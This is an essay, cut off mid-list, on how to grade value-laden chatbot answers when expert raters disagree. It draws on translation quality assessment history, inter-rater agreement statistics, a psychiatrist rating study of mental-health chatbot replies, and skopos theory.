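# Grading value-laden AI answers when expert raters disagree: what translation quality assessment offers

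## Value-laden AI answers and the practice of grading translations

A value-laden answer is an AI output whose quality depends partly on moral, cultural or professional values on which informed people differ. Chatbots produce such answers when people ask, for example, about ending a marriage or how much to tell a dying relative. Developers have people, often experts in the subject, grade these answers. Even competent, careful experts may disagree because they hold different standards.

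Grading translations poses a similar problem. A sentence can usually be translated in several acceptable ways, and qualified judges differ over which is best. Examiners must still pass or fail candidates, and researchers must still decide which translation program did better. The methods they and others use to judge translations are called translation quality assessment.

### What makes an answer value-laden

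Few answers are value-laden all the way through. An invented example, which will serve from here on, shows the mixture. A user asks a chatbot whether to move their mother, who can still decide for herself, into a care home against her wish. Three things in the reply matter for grading it:

- P1 is a false claim that a child may decide for a competent parent.
- P2 is advice that the carer's wellbeing comes first.
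- P3 is an omission: the reply does not mention home care.

Three qualified raters grade the reply. Rater 1 puts the mother's autonomy first, Rater 2 family duty, and Rater 3 the carer's health. Anyone can check P1 against the law, so the raters don't have to take it on trust. They disagree about P2. Rater 3 might have written it, but Rater 1 would object that it leaves out the mother's wish, and Rater 2 would object that a child owes her more than that. P3 is harder to classify. Whether the family could get home care is a question of fact, but how serious it is to omit that option depends on what the rater thinks the user needed to hear.

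*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) makes a related distinction between "consensus" and "pluralism" issues, with different grading instructions for each. On a consensus issue, the answer must meet minimum legal and moral standards. On a pluralism issue, the grader looks for inclusiveness, neutrality and sensitivity to local culture. The distinction helps, though it seems to fit single statements better than whole replies (the care-home reply would need both sets of instructions). Not everyone considers even-handedness neutral, either. Rater 1 could reasonably hold that an even-handed reply to a plan for overriding a competent adult is a poor one.

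More evidence would probably not settle P2. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) traces conflicts of this kind to ethical questions that have no universally accepted answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likewise holds that neither accuracy metrics nor aggregation can resolve fundamental conflicts of value. Its method compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and sets no moral standard. A developer can learn from this whose views a model's answers resemble, but someone still has to judge whether the user in the example got a good reply.

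### How experts grade, and where the grades go

One common way to grade answers is with a rubric, a written list of criteria with a numerical scale for each. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had psychiatrists use five-point scales to score chatbot replies to mental-health questions on eight factors, grouped under safety and quality.

The other common method is to show the rater two replies and ask which is better. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that such comparisons dominate outside translation and attributes this to a lack of procedures for giving absolute scores. Its examples include Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two models' replies. A preference is simple to give but carries little information. If Rater 3 prefers the care-home reply to one that urges the user to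 respect the mother's wish, the record shows only that the care-home reply won. It doesn't mention P1, which Rater 3 may well have noticed.

Some researchers try to avoid grading free text. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of language models on everyday value dilemmas, converts open-ended questions to multiple choice because annotators often disagree on whether value reasoning is reasonable. This should make scoring more consistent, but the score no longer covers everything a user would read. For example, an omission such as P3 can hardly show up in a choice between fixed options.

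Jafari and colleagues describe how developers use raters' grades. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use raters' preferences to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preferences. Safety filters such as Llama Guard are trained on text that people have labeled safe or unsafe. In benchmarks, human ratings serve as the truth against which models are measured.

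When raters disagree, developers usually average their ratings and treat the differences as noise. Few seem to check whether that is right. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, most of which gave no figures for agreement between raters. The number of experts can also be small, since about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialized field. The standards of a handful of people may therefore shape what many users read.

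Mental health is a large-scale example of this practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut responses that fell short of its desired behavior by 65 to 80%. The company keeps internal guides that define ideal behavior in such conversations, but the expert raters agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

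In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists with similar training agreed poorly even though they shared a rubric. Interviews suggested that they used different frameworks, the coherent sets of standards that raters bring to the task. A clinician's framework draws on medical guidelines and on professional, personal and cultural experience. Jafari argues in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) that averaging across frameworks steers a model toward "no one's ideal at all".

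### Translation grading from 1966 to 2026

Researchers were already trying to measure translation quality in the 1950s, but the experiment that people still cite comes from *Language and Machines* (National Research Council, 1966). This was the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed machine translation in the United States. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) reasoned that a translation has two main characteristics, intelligibility and fidelity to the sense of the original, and that in principle it can have either without the other.

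Carroll's raters scored intelligibility from 1 ("hopelessly unintelligible") to 9 without looking at the original. They scored fidelity indirectly, by reading a translated sentence, then the original or a careful English version of it, and judging how much information the second reading added. More added information indicated a less faithful translation.

The material was three human and three machine translations of a Soviet book on machines and thought. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates without Russian and eighteen English speakers who read scientific Russian each rated 144 sentences, after an hour of instruction and practice. No rater saw two translations of the same sentence. Among the undergraduates, average intelligibility ranged from 7.36 to 8.30 for the human translations and from 4.73 to 5.72 for the machine ones. Raters differed relatively little, but enough that Carroll advised using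 at least three or four.

That result is encouraging, but it is a weak precedent for contested matters. In 1966 the gap between human and machine translations was so wide that raters with different standards could all have seen it. Average scores for intelligibility and fidelity were also almost perfectly correlated, so raters rarely had to decide which mattered more.

The next large program also ran into disagreement among experts. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, needed to compare three translation systems it was funding, which worked on rival principles. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that the first evaluation, in 1992, used a panel of professional translators, who graded the output much as the US government graded human translators. The organizers had trouble finding enough experts who could commit a week or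 more, and even more trouble bringing them to a consensus. Machine errors were also so numerous that the organizers had to alter the grading limits, and in the end they abandoned the panel.

Instead, they asked literate English speakers who did not know the source language to judge adequacy and fluency separately. Adequacy is how closely a text keeps to what its source says. To judge it, the evaluators went through a professional translation fragment by fragment and rated how much of its information they could find in the machine's version. Fluency is whether each sentence reads like good English. The third measure was a multiple-choice comprehension test.

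ARPA responded to the experts' disagreement by no longer asking experts for a verdict and instead splitting the question into parts that other people could judge. But when thirty evaluators made an average of 769 judgments each in a day in January 1994, White and colleagues still found significant differences between the evaluators.

The field's habits since 2006 have come largely from WMT, a yearly workshop and later conference where teams submit translation systems for comparison. For WMT's first human evaluation, reported in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, Koehn and Monz (2006) had participants and volunteers grade adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. The adequacy scale ran from "None" to "All Meaning", and the judges got no instructions beyond such labels. Each judge's average adequacy grade fell between 2.56 and 4.13.

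Some of that spread may come from the systems, since the judges did not all see the same ones. The grades for different languages also look suspicious. BLEU, an automatic score that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, was 28.33 for English into French and 14.01 for English into German, but the human judges gave the German translations higher grades on both scales. Koehn and Monz attributed this to different people judging each language pair.

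*Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that the organizers dropped the five-point scales after 2007 because the judges' grades were biased in different directions and nobody saw a clear way to combine them. WMT introduced ranking in 2007 and used it alone from 2011. Each judge put several outputs in order, usually five, which yields ten pairwise comparisons.

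A strict judge and a lenient one can produce the same ranking, so ranking removed one source of disagreement. But agreement stayed fairly low and fell rapidly as sentences got longer, and a system could rank lower because it was randomly compared too often with a very good one. After a pilot in 2016, WMT moved to direct assessment, in which the judge scores one output at a time. By the time of *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation* (2018), the official measure was adequacy on a 100-point scale.

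A score of 62 doesn't show why a rater chose it, and evaluators have recently moved toward marking errors. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), expert raters mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity. ESA (Error Span Annotation) drops the categories and adds an overall score from 0 to 100. Interest in kinds of error is old (the ALPAC report has an appendix on common ones), but error marking became WMT's main method of human evaluation only recently. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used professional annotators throughout, with ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two.

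Human translations reached the top group in only six of the fifteen language pairs that year. Raters now often have to choose between outputs that are all good, so their task is closer to grading a modern chatbot than the task in Carroll's experiment was. For its latest campaign, WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare outputs directly. It also planned to attach instructions to each sample, for instance on formality. Failing to follow these instructions counts as a translation error.

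Translation judges still disagree after sixty years of changes in grading methods. Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, still describes human evaluation as "struggling with inter-annotator agreement". *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) adds that evaluators differ in skills, training, motivation and leniency. This history is useful as a record of how each method affected disagreement and why the organizers kept or dropped that method, but it offers no way to eliminate disagreement.

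### Scholars, examiners and the translation industry

Scholars, certification examiners and the translation industry also grade translations, each for different reasons. Scholars want to understand a translation as much as to judge it. Katharina Reiss published a book on the categories and criteria of translation criticism in 1971, and Gideon Toury proposed describing translations by the norms of the place and time in which readers received them. Certification examiners have the narrower task of deciding whether a candidate is fit to practice, so they need a pass mark. Translation industry standards give a client and a supplier common terms for deciding whether a delivered text is good enough.

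These traditions sometimes borrow from one another. ARPA, for example, adopted a scheme for grading human translators, then had to adapt it because ARPA's purpose was different. The same problem could arise with AI answers. WMT can tolerate considerable disagreement over any one sentence because it compares systems by averaging over many sentences. A developer who must decide whether one reply to a suicidal user is safe can't rely on averaging in this way. That decision seems closer to a client's decision about whether to accept a delivered translation, or an examiner's about whether to pass a candidate.

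### How far the analogy goes

Translations and value-laden answers are both hard to grade because many outputs are defensible and no answer key exists. White and colleagues observed that judgments of whether a translation is correct are highly subjective even among experts, and one could say the same of advice about a care home. The grades also have similar uses. Researchers fine-tune language models on human grades of translations to make automatic metrics, much as AI developers train reward models, and WMT (2026) ranks such metrics by how well their scores correlate with human ones.

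A translation, however, has a source text. Two raters who disagree about a translation can go back to the same original sentence and look for what the translator added, dropped or changed. Carroll's fidelity scale depended on this, and ARPA's fragments did so indirectly. A reference translation is only one acceptable answer among many, and WMT planned to do without human references for many language pairs in 2026, though it would still need the source texts.

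Most value-laden answers have no equivalent of a source text, though some do, such as a summary of a court ruling or an explanation of a religious text. In the care-home reply, the law can serve as the source for P1, and a list of local services might do so for some of P3. For P2 there is only the user's question, and Raters 1 and 3 could read it closely together and still disagree. A grading practice that settles disputes by sending raters back to the source is therefore likely to help with P1 and do little for P2. Practices that depend less on a source are more likely to carry over, but even their transfer is an inference until someone tries them on value-laden answers.

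## Measuring disagreement and separating its kinds

A developer whose raters disagree needs to know why before choosing a remedy. Two grades for the care-home reply may differ because one rater overlooked the false legal claim (P1) or because the raters disagree about the advice (P2). Agreement statistics combine both kinds of disagreement into one number, which is easy to overinterpret.

### Four sources of difference

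Inattention is the simplest source of disagreement. A rater skips a sentence, misreads the question or clicks the wrong button, and would change the grade if someone pointed out the mistake.

An offset is a constant difference in strictness. Rater 1 may score every reply two points lower than Rater 3 and still rank them in the same order.

Order disagreement occurs when raters differ about which of two replies is better. Rater 1 prefers a reply that respects the mother's wish, and Rater 3 prefers one that protects the carer. Adjusting the grades for strictness cannot remove this disagreement.

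Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) cites figures from WMT's 2013 campaign, in which some judges did the same task more than once. Their agreement with their own earlier judgments had a kappa of at most 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two raters are unlikely to agree with each other much more than each agrees with themselves.

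An offset can reflect a rater's principles, as a disagreement about order can, so it is not always a nuisance. A rater who thinks a chatbot must always say it is not a professional will give nearly every reply a low grade if nearly every reply leaves this out. In the data, these low grades look the same as ordinary strictness.

### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same grade. It can mislead when one grade is very common. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 replies safe and 10 unsafe, and they agree on 84. If both had handed out their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

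κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of agreement, and Pe is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is poor. The 71 to 77% agreement among OpenAI's mental health experts seems to be a raw percentage, so it is hard to tell how good that agreement is.

Kappa compares two raters at a time. In its basic form it also treats every mismatch alike, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and can take the size of a difference into account. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

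α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average difference between the grades that different raters gave the same reply. De is the average difference between any two grades in the whole set, regardless of rater or reply. The interval version of alpha, which suits scales with even steps, uses squared differences. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when their grades for one reply differ as much as grades drawn at random, and negative when they differ even more. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and distrust data below 0.667.

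The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a ratio of variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each measurement as a sum of four parts. For a graded reply, these are the overall mean, the reply's distance from that mean, the rater's offset, and a remainder. If V(reply), V(offset) and V(rest) are the variances of the last three parts, the ICC has two main forms:

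absolute-agreement ICC = V(reply) / (V(reply) + V(offset) + V(rest))

consistency ICC = V(reply) / (V(reply) + V(rest))

The absolute-agreement form counts offsets as error, while the consistency form ignores them. The right choice depends on what the grades are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of researchers choosing photographs by their ratings. Offsets hardly matter if the researchers want the highest- and lowest-ranked faces, but they do matter if the researchers want every face above a fixed score. Similarly, a developer can tolerate offsets when comparing two chatbots, but not when blocking every reply graded below 3.

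An ICC also depends on how much the replies vary. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* distinguishes reliability, the ability to tell items apart, from agreement, the degree to which scores are identical. The ICC measures reliability, so if all the replies are about equally good, V(reply) is close to zero and the ICC will be low, even if the raters never differ by more than a point.

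### A worked case

Rater X gives four replies the grades 5, 4, 5 and 4. Rater Y gives the same replies 3, 2, 3 and 2. They agree completely about which replies are better, but Y is always two points stricter.

The replies' average grades are 4, 3, 4 and 3, and the raters' average grades are 4.5 and 2.5. The offset accounts for the whole difference between X and Y, so V(rest) is zero. The standard formulas estimate V(reply) at 1/3 and V(offset) at 2. Consistency ICC is therefore 1, while absolute-agreement ICC is (1/3) / (1/3 + 2), or about 0.14.

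The two grades for each reply differ by 2, so Do for interval alpha is 2 squared, or 4. The eight grades are two each of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the average squared difference across all pairs of them is 20/7, or about 2.86. Alpha is 1 − 4/2.86, or −0.4.

Suppose Y gives 4, 5, 4 and 5 instead. The offset is gone, and Y ranks the replies in the opposite order from X.

| | Y gives 3, 2, 3, 2 | Y gives 4, 5, 4, 5 |
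|---|---|---|
| Order compared with X | identical | reversed |
| Interval alpha | −0.4 | −0.75 |
| Consistency ICC | 1 | −1 |

Alpha is negative in both cases. A negative alpha can come from an offset alone, so it doesn't show that raters prefer different replies. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC when offsets are present. A consistency figure well above the absolute-agreement figure points to an offset.

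### Separating the sources

With one round of grading, an ICC can only separate offsets from everything else. Liljequist and colleagues put a rater's particular reaction to a particular item in the same remainder as random error, V(rest), so inattention, self-inconsistency and disagreement about order all end up there.

Generalizability theory, which researchers use in both language and translation testing, divides variance further. When raters grade the same replies again after a gap, researchers can estimate separate variances for replies, raters, the interaction between the two, and changes from one occasion to the next. If Rater 1 prefers one care-home reply both times and Rater 3 prefers another both times, the difference belongs to the interaction, which is where order disagreement appears. If their preferences flip between occasions, the difference counts as self-inconsistency.

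The same estimates show how reliable an average over two, five or ten raters would be, and whether another rater or another reading would improve it more. Whether to average scores from raters with different standards at all is a policy choice that the estimates can't settle.

Many-facet Rasch models, also common in language and translation testing, work with the probability of each grade. A typical version is:

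log (P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality of the reply − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for grade k

P(k) is the probability that a given rater gives a given reply the grade k on a given criterion. A program estimates all the terms together on one scale. An examiner can then correct a candidate's result for strict markers, if the markers' assignments overlap enough to link them.

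The program also reports how well each rater's grades fit the model. Erratic grades fit badly, which can reveal inattention or inconsistency. But a rater who consistently applies a minority framework may also fit badly. A developer who drops every rater with a poor fit could lose one with a distinct and defensible standard, so it seems wise to look first for a pattern in the misfit, such as unusual strictness on one criterion and ordinary grading on the rest.

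Neither method identifies inattention on its own. Asking raters to recheck their most unusual grades, or including a few replies with errors that nobody could defend, would test for it more directly. Applying these models to value-laden answers is also an extrapolation from their use in testing, where examiners usually try to apply one common standard.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

These distinctions matter for interpreting the psychiatrists' grades in the study by Jafari and colleagues. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. They collected 90 replies from each of four models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

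Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, grading practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then graded all 360 replies alone on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each reply. The ICC figures below measure absolute agreement between single raters, and the last three columns give each rater's average grade.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
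|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
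| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues count an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and every factor was below that. Averaging the three raters' grades raised the ICCs only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Clinicians can agree more closely than this, as they did in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk.

Part of the reason may be that the replies were too similar. Most averages lie between 3.5 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and such small variance between replies can lower an ICC. Raters A and B gave identical grades in 38% of their comparisons, and Raters A and C in 33%. Still, grades used to train a model need to distinguish good replies from bad ones, and these do so poorly.

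To find where disagreement was greatest, the researchers calculated how far the three grades for each reply were from their average. The mean distance was 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest was 0.461, for replies that risked punishing behavior linked to ADHD. The paper's abstract ranks suicide and self-harm first, although the mean distance for hallucinations was slightly higher.

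The gap of 0.137 between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256), but it is a small fraction of a point. The most disputed individual replies are a stronger reason for concern, because seven of the top ten were about suicide or self-harm.

The raters differed most on boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C scored 332 of the 360 replies as 2, while Rater A used only 3, 4 and 5.

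After the grading, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that the three held different clinical frameworks. Rater A put safety first and began by asking of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little else. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Rater C stressed cultural context. Since a chatbot can't know a user's circumstances, Rater C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

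### From the numbers to the principles

Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement was principled and that better measurement would not resolve it. They treat the negative alpha on boundaries as a sign of this, and write that when one rater scored high, "others systematically scored low". The raters did differ this way in the level of their grades, but the worked case shows that they need not have ranked the answers in opposite orders.

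On boundaries, the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.087, with a confidence interval entirely above zero. The consistency ICC must also be positive, because the formulas for the two forms have the same numerator and so always give the same sign in a study like this. This suggests that, on the whole, the psychiatrists ordered the replies in weakly similar ways, and that the negative alpha came from the difference in the level of their scores.

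The three published averages on boundaries give a rough estimate of 0.82 for V(offset). Judging by the spread of Raters A's and C's grades, V(reply) and V(rest) probably total between 0.3 and 0.6. The offset would then account for more than half of the variance, and the consistency ICC would be around 0.2 to 0.3. Correcting for strictness would improve agreement a good deal, but it would still be poor. In any case, Rater C's grades give little information about the order of the replies, because 92% of those grades are the same.

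This also affects another of the paper's figures. Rater C gave a 2 on boundaries to 96% of the replies that Rater A gave a 4, but also to 92% of all replies. Rater A's grade therefore made little difference to how often Rater C gave a 2, and the 96% is weak evidence of systematic opposition.

A more serious problem is that the paper's results section and appendix contradict each other on what the harm scores mean. In the appendix, higher scores mean less harm. On likelihood of harm, for example, 1 means that someone would almost certainly act on harmful content, and 5 means that there is no such likelihood. The interface showed these descriptions to the raters. Rater C gave the highest scores on both harm factors, so if Rater C followed the descriptions, Rater C saw the least harm of the three. The results section instead treats higher scores as more harm. It concludes that Rater C found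 the replies both more harmful and less adequate than the others did, which "suggests a unified clinical framework".

This removes one argument for a unified framework, but Rater C's position is still coherent, because a clinician can think a reply harmless and still inadequate. The corrected reading also shows that Rater C was the most lenient rater on harm and by far the strictest on empathy and boundaries. Careless or generally severe grading is unlikely to produce that pattern, so it gives some support to the idea that Rater C applied a distinct standard.

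The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement on boundaries. It describes a 2 as having "No disclaimer" and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor but never says "I am an AI" fits half of each description. Rater C seems to have scored by the missing disclaimer, while Rater A thought it enough that a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. They disagree about what a chatbot owes its users, but each could find support in the rubric's wording.

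Much of the case for principled disagreement therefore depends on the interviews. They are good evidence that the psychiatrists could give reasons for their grades, and Rater C's stated rule closely matches the run of 2s. But the psychiatrists gave these reasons after they had finished grading, and people can come up with a principle to explain what began as a habit. The researchers also searched the transcripts for explanations of statistical patterns they had already found.

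Each framework also had only one representative among the three raters, so nobody can tell whether other psychiatrists who stress cultural context would grade as Rater C did. A stronger test would use several raters for each framework, have them state their standards first, and then check whether those standards predict their grades. Jafari and colleagues recommend that raters declare their frameworks in advance, and they call for replication with other panels.

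They also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the psychiatrists were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness, though it gives no figures. The poll makes it less likely that the three raters were unusual in disagreeing, but it doesn't explain why psychiatrists disagree.

Each psychiatrist graded each reply only once, so their self-inconsistency is unmeasured. Some of what looks like order disagreement could be a rater's own variation from day to day, and the psychiatrists would have to grade some replies again to show how much. The researchers have released the individual grades, so others could fit a Rasch model to them and estimate each rater's severity on each factor.

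How developers can use such grades depends partly on whether raters differ by a constant offset or in how they order the replies. Jafari and colleagues warn that reward models would learn the raters' idiosyncrasies. However, their psychiatrists graded replies one at a time. If they compared replies instead, a constant offset would disappear, as it did in WMT's rankings. The result on boundaries is more worrying for safety filters and pass marks. If the pass mark were 3, Rater A would pass every reply and Rater C would fail at least 332.

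### Why translation annotators disagree

Translation researchers have studied which disagreements better instructions could remove. Lommel and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in 150 sentences for each of four language pairs, such as Spanish into English. They chose sentences that needed only one to three corrections, so that errors would rarely overlap. Three to five annotators worked on each language pair, choosing from a list of error types that included mistranslation, omission and word order.

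Agreement was low, with kappas between 0.18 and 0.36 for the pairs of annotators compared. The annotators differed in how much they marked as well as in what they marked. In the same sentences translated from Spanish into English, one annotator found 98 errors and another found 255.

The kappas overstate many of the disagreements. In one Spanish sentence, two annotators found the same two kinds of error, but one marked "sido" where the other marked "había sido". Because the researchers compared the annotations word by word, the pair's kappa was only 0.53. Comparing only the kinds of error would have shown perfect agreement. A developer who asks raters to mark faults in a chatbot's reply could similarly underestimate agreement if two raters object to the same advice but highlight different sentences.

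Lommel and colleagues thought they could reduce confusion between categories. Annotators often couldn't decide between "mistranslation" and "terminology", or between a general label and a more specific one beneath it, so the researchers revised the categories, improved the guidelines and wrote a decision tree for choosing between them. They didn't expect this to remove all disagreement. Translators also differed over whether something was an error at all, or serious enough to mark, and the researchers attributed this partly to dialect, education and personal opinion.

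Popović (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, examined the causes of disagreement in more detail. Fifteen students and researchers in computational linguistics marked errors in English user reviews that had been machine-translated into Croatian and Serbian. To assess adequacy, they read each translation alongside the English and marked whatever changed the meaning. To assess comprehension, they read the translation alone and marked whatever was hard to understand. Alpha was 0.61 for adequacy and 0.51 for comprehension.

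In another dataset, where annotators were simply asked to highlight the errors, alpha was only 0.201. Popović concluded that a clear criterion can improve agreement. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the second dataset had only eleven sentences with several annotators, covered a different language pair, and its annotators were told to ignore omissions and word order.

Popović then identified the error in each marked passage and measured how much two evaluators' markings overlapped, from zero when they had no words in common to 100% when they marked exactly the same words. For adequacy, the overlap was about 84% for untranslated and mistranslated words but only 35% for omissions. Some evaluators inserted one mark for a whole missing phrase, while others inserted one for each missing word. Popović thought more precise instructions would fix this and also help with verb forms and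 names.

One of the disputes over names has a close parallel in the psychiatrists' grades. A translation gave a game's title once in the target language and once as its English abbreviation. One evaluator marked the translated title as an error, and the other marked the abbreviation. Neither was wrong, since the target language had no settled convention. Popović suggests adopting a rule for each kind of name, such as marking every translated personal name as an error. Such a rule produces agreement by decision, without anyone discovering which evaluator was right.

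The rubric for boundaries could have included a rule like that, such as a maximum score of 2 for any reply without an explicit disclaimer. Raters A and C would then probably have agreed much more often, though they might still have disagreed about whether the rule was a good one. Whoever wrote the rubric would have settled a question of values before grading began, and anyone using the grades would need to know which answer they had chosen.

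Popović considered other disagreements inherent in the task, especially those over negation and over phrases that need thorough rewording. Each evaluator had their own correct translation in mind and marked the machine's version against it. Raters 1 and 3 may likewise each judge the care-home reply against their own ideal. Two ideal translations of a sentence should mean much the same thing, but the two raters' ideal replies could lead a family to opposite decisions. So Popović's advice not to worry about some unavoidable disagreement is harder to follow when the user has to act on the answer.

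## Stating the purpose and audience before grading

Two raters may have different ideal replies in mind because they picture different families. For the care-home question, Rater 3 may imagine a daughter who hasn't slept properly for months, and Rater 1 may imagine a son who would like to sell the house, and the user's question fits both. Translators have a similar problem, since a leaflet for surgeons needs different sentences from one for patients. They usually write down who the text is for, and what it is for, before anyone translates or grades it.

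### Skopos theory and the translation brief

The linguist Hans Vermeer proposed a theory of this habit in 1978, and he and Katharina Reiss developed it in a 1984 book. They called it skopos theory, from the Greek word for purpose. Its main rule, as Nord (2007) explains in *Function plus Loyalty*, is that a translation's purpose determines how the translator should produce it. The original is an "offer of information", and the translation is no longer judged against its wording. The same text can therefore have several good translations that serve different purposes.

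The client states the purpose in a brief, which describes the readers, the medium, the occasion and what the text should achieve. A university might say it wants a web page translated for foreign applicants and their parents. A grader who knows this has grounds to mark down an abbreviation that only local students would understand.

Nord's example is a German New Testament that she and her husband, the theologian Klaus Berger, published in 1999. The Greek word *porneia* covers prostitution, adultery, incest and more. German Bibles usually translate it as *Unzucht*, an old legal term for indecency, and Nord thinks modern readers assume it doesn't apply to them. She and Berger wanted to make a foreign culture understandable, so in several places they used the modern word *Sex*, and one of Paul's letters now mentions a "sex scandal". A reviewer called this kind of modernization "completely idiotic".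 Nord answers that the preface had explained the purpose and method, so critics could judge only whether the translation achieved its purpose.

Her answer would make grading much easier, because the reviewer's own idea of a proper Bible would no longer count, but it goes too far. A reviewer can agree that the translation does what its preface promised and still think that its purpose is a bad one for a Bible. Stating the purpose helps to separate complaints about the purpose from complaints about execution, but it resolves only those about execution.

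### Loyalty as a limit on purpose

Other critics worried that a client could order a translation that misrepresents the author. Nord quotes Anthony Pym's charge that the theory produces "mercenary experts" who will serve any purpose that pays. She concedes that people could easily read the rule as "the end justifies the means".

Her remedy, which she introduced in 1989, is loyalty, the translator's responsibility to the author, the client and the readers. Fidelity, by contrast, is a relation between two texts. A loyal translator doesn't reverse the author's intentions, and tells readers when the translation departs from what they expect and why. Loyalty doesn't require doing what everyone wants, which may be impossible when they want different things.

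This rules out the worst cases, but it does not rank the three parties when their interests conflict, and Nord leaves the translator to mediate. The author's intentions are also open to dispute. In the opening of John's Gospel, the Greek can mean that the darkness failed to understand the light or failed to overcome it. Nord and Berger chose the second reading, partly because someone seeking converts would be unlikely to begin by telling them that the effort was hopeless. That argument is reasonable, but an equally loyal scholar could choose the first reading.

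### Overt and covert translation

Juliane House thinks a grader needs to know more than a translation's purpose. In *Translation Quality Assessment* (2001), she objects that skopos theorists never define a text's "function" well enough for anyone to establish whether a translation fulfills it. In her model, the grader analyzes both the original and the translation for subject matter, the relationship between writer and reader, medium and genre, then compares the results. The type of translation determines which differences count as faults.

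An overt translation is openly a translation. It gives readers access to a text that belongs to another culture, such as a work by a revered author, and should stay close to the original in wording, style and genre. A covert translation works like an original text in its new culture. It must keep the original's function and genre, but the translator may change the wording and style through what House calls a "cultural filter". She wants these changes to be based on research. Several studies, for example, have found that German and English speakers differ in how direct and explicit they tend to be. Without evidence of a difference, the translator should assume there is none. She calls a text with a new purpose, such as a children's edition, a version rather than a translation.

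Two graders could easily disagree about the same change if one took the text for an overt translation and the other for a covert one. Telling them which it is should remove that disagreement. A roughly similar distinction applies to value-laden answers. A user who asks what their church teaches about caring for parents wants a report, while a user who asks what to do wants advice. A rater who mistook the report for advice might call it one-sided, even though the user asked only for the church's teaching.

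House's demand for evidence could also apply to grading AI answers. If Rater 2 marks a reply down because families like this one take filial duty seriously, it is fair to ask what in the conversation shows that this family does.

### Specifications in the translation industry

The translation industry has formalized the brief. Under the American standard ASTM F2575, *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025), the client and the translation provider agree on written specifications before work begins. Translators follow these specifications, and reviewers later evaluate the work against them.

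The previous edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2023), has clients and providers consider, among other things:

- the audience and purpose of the translation, which may differ from the original's (a text written to entertain may be translated to teach);
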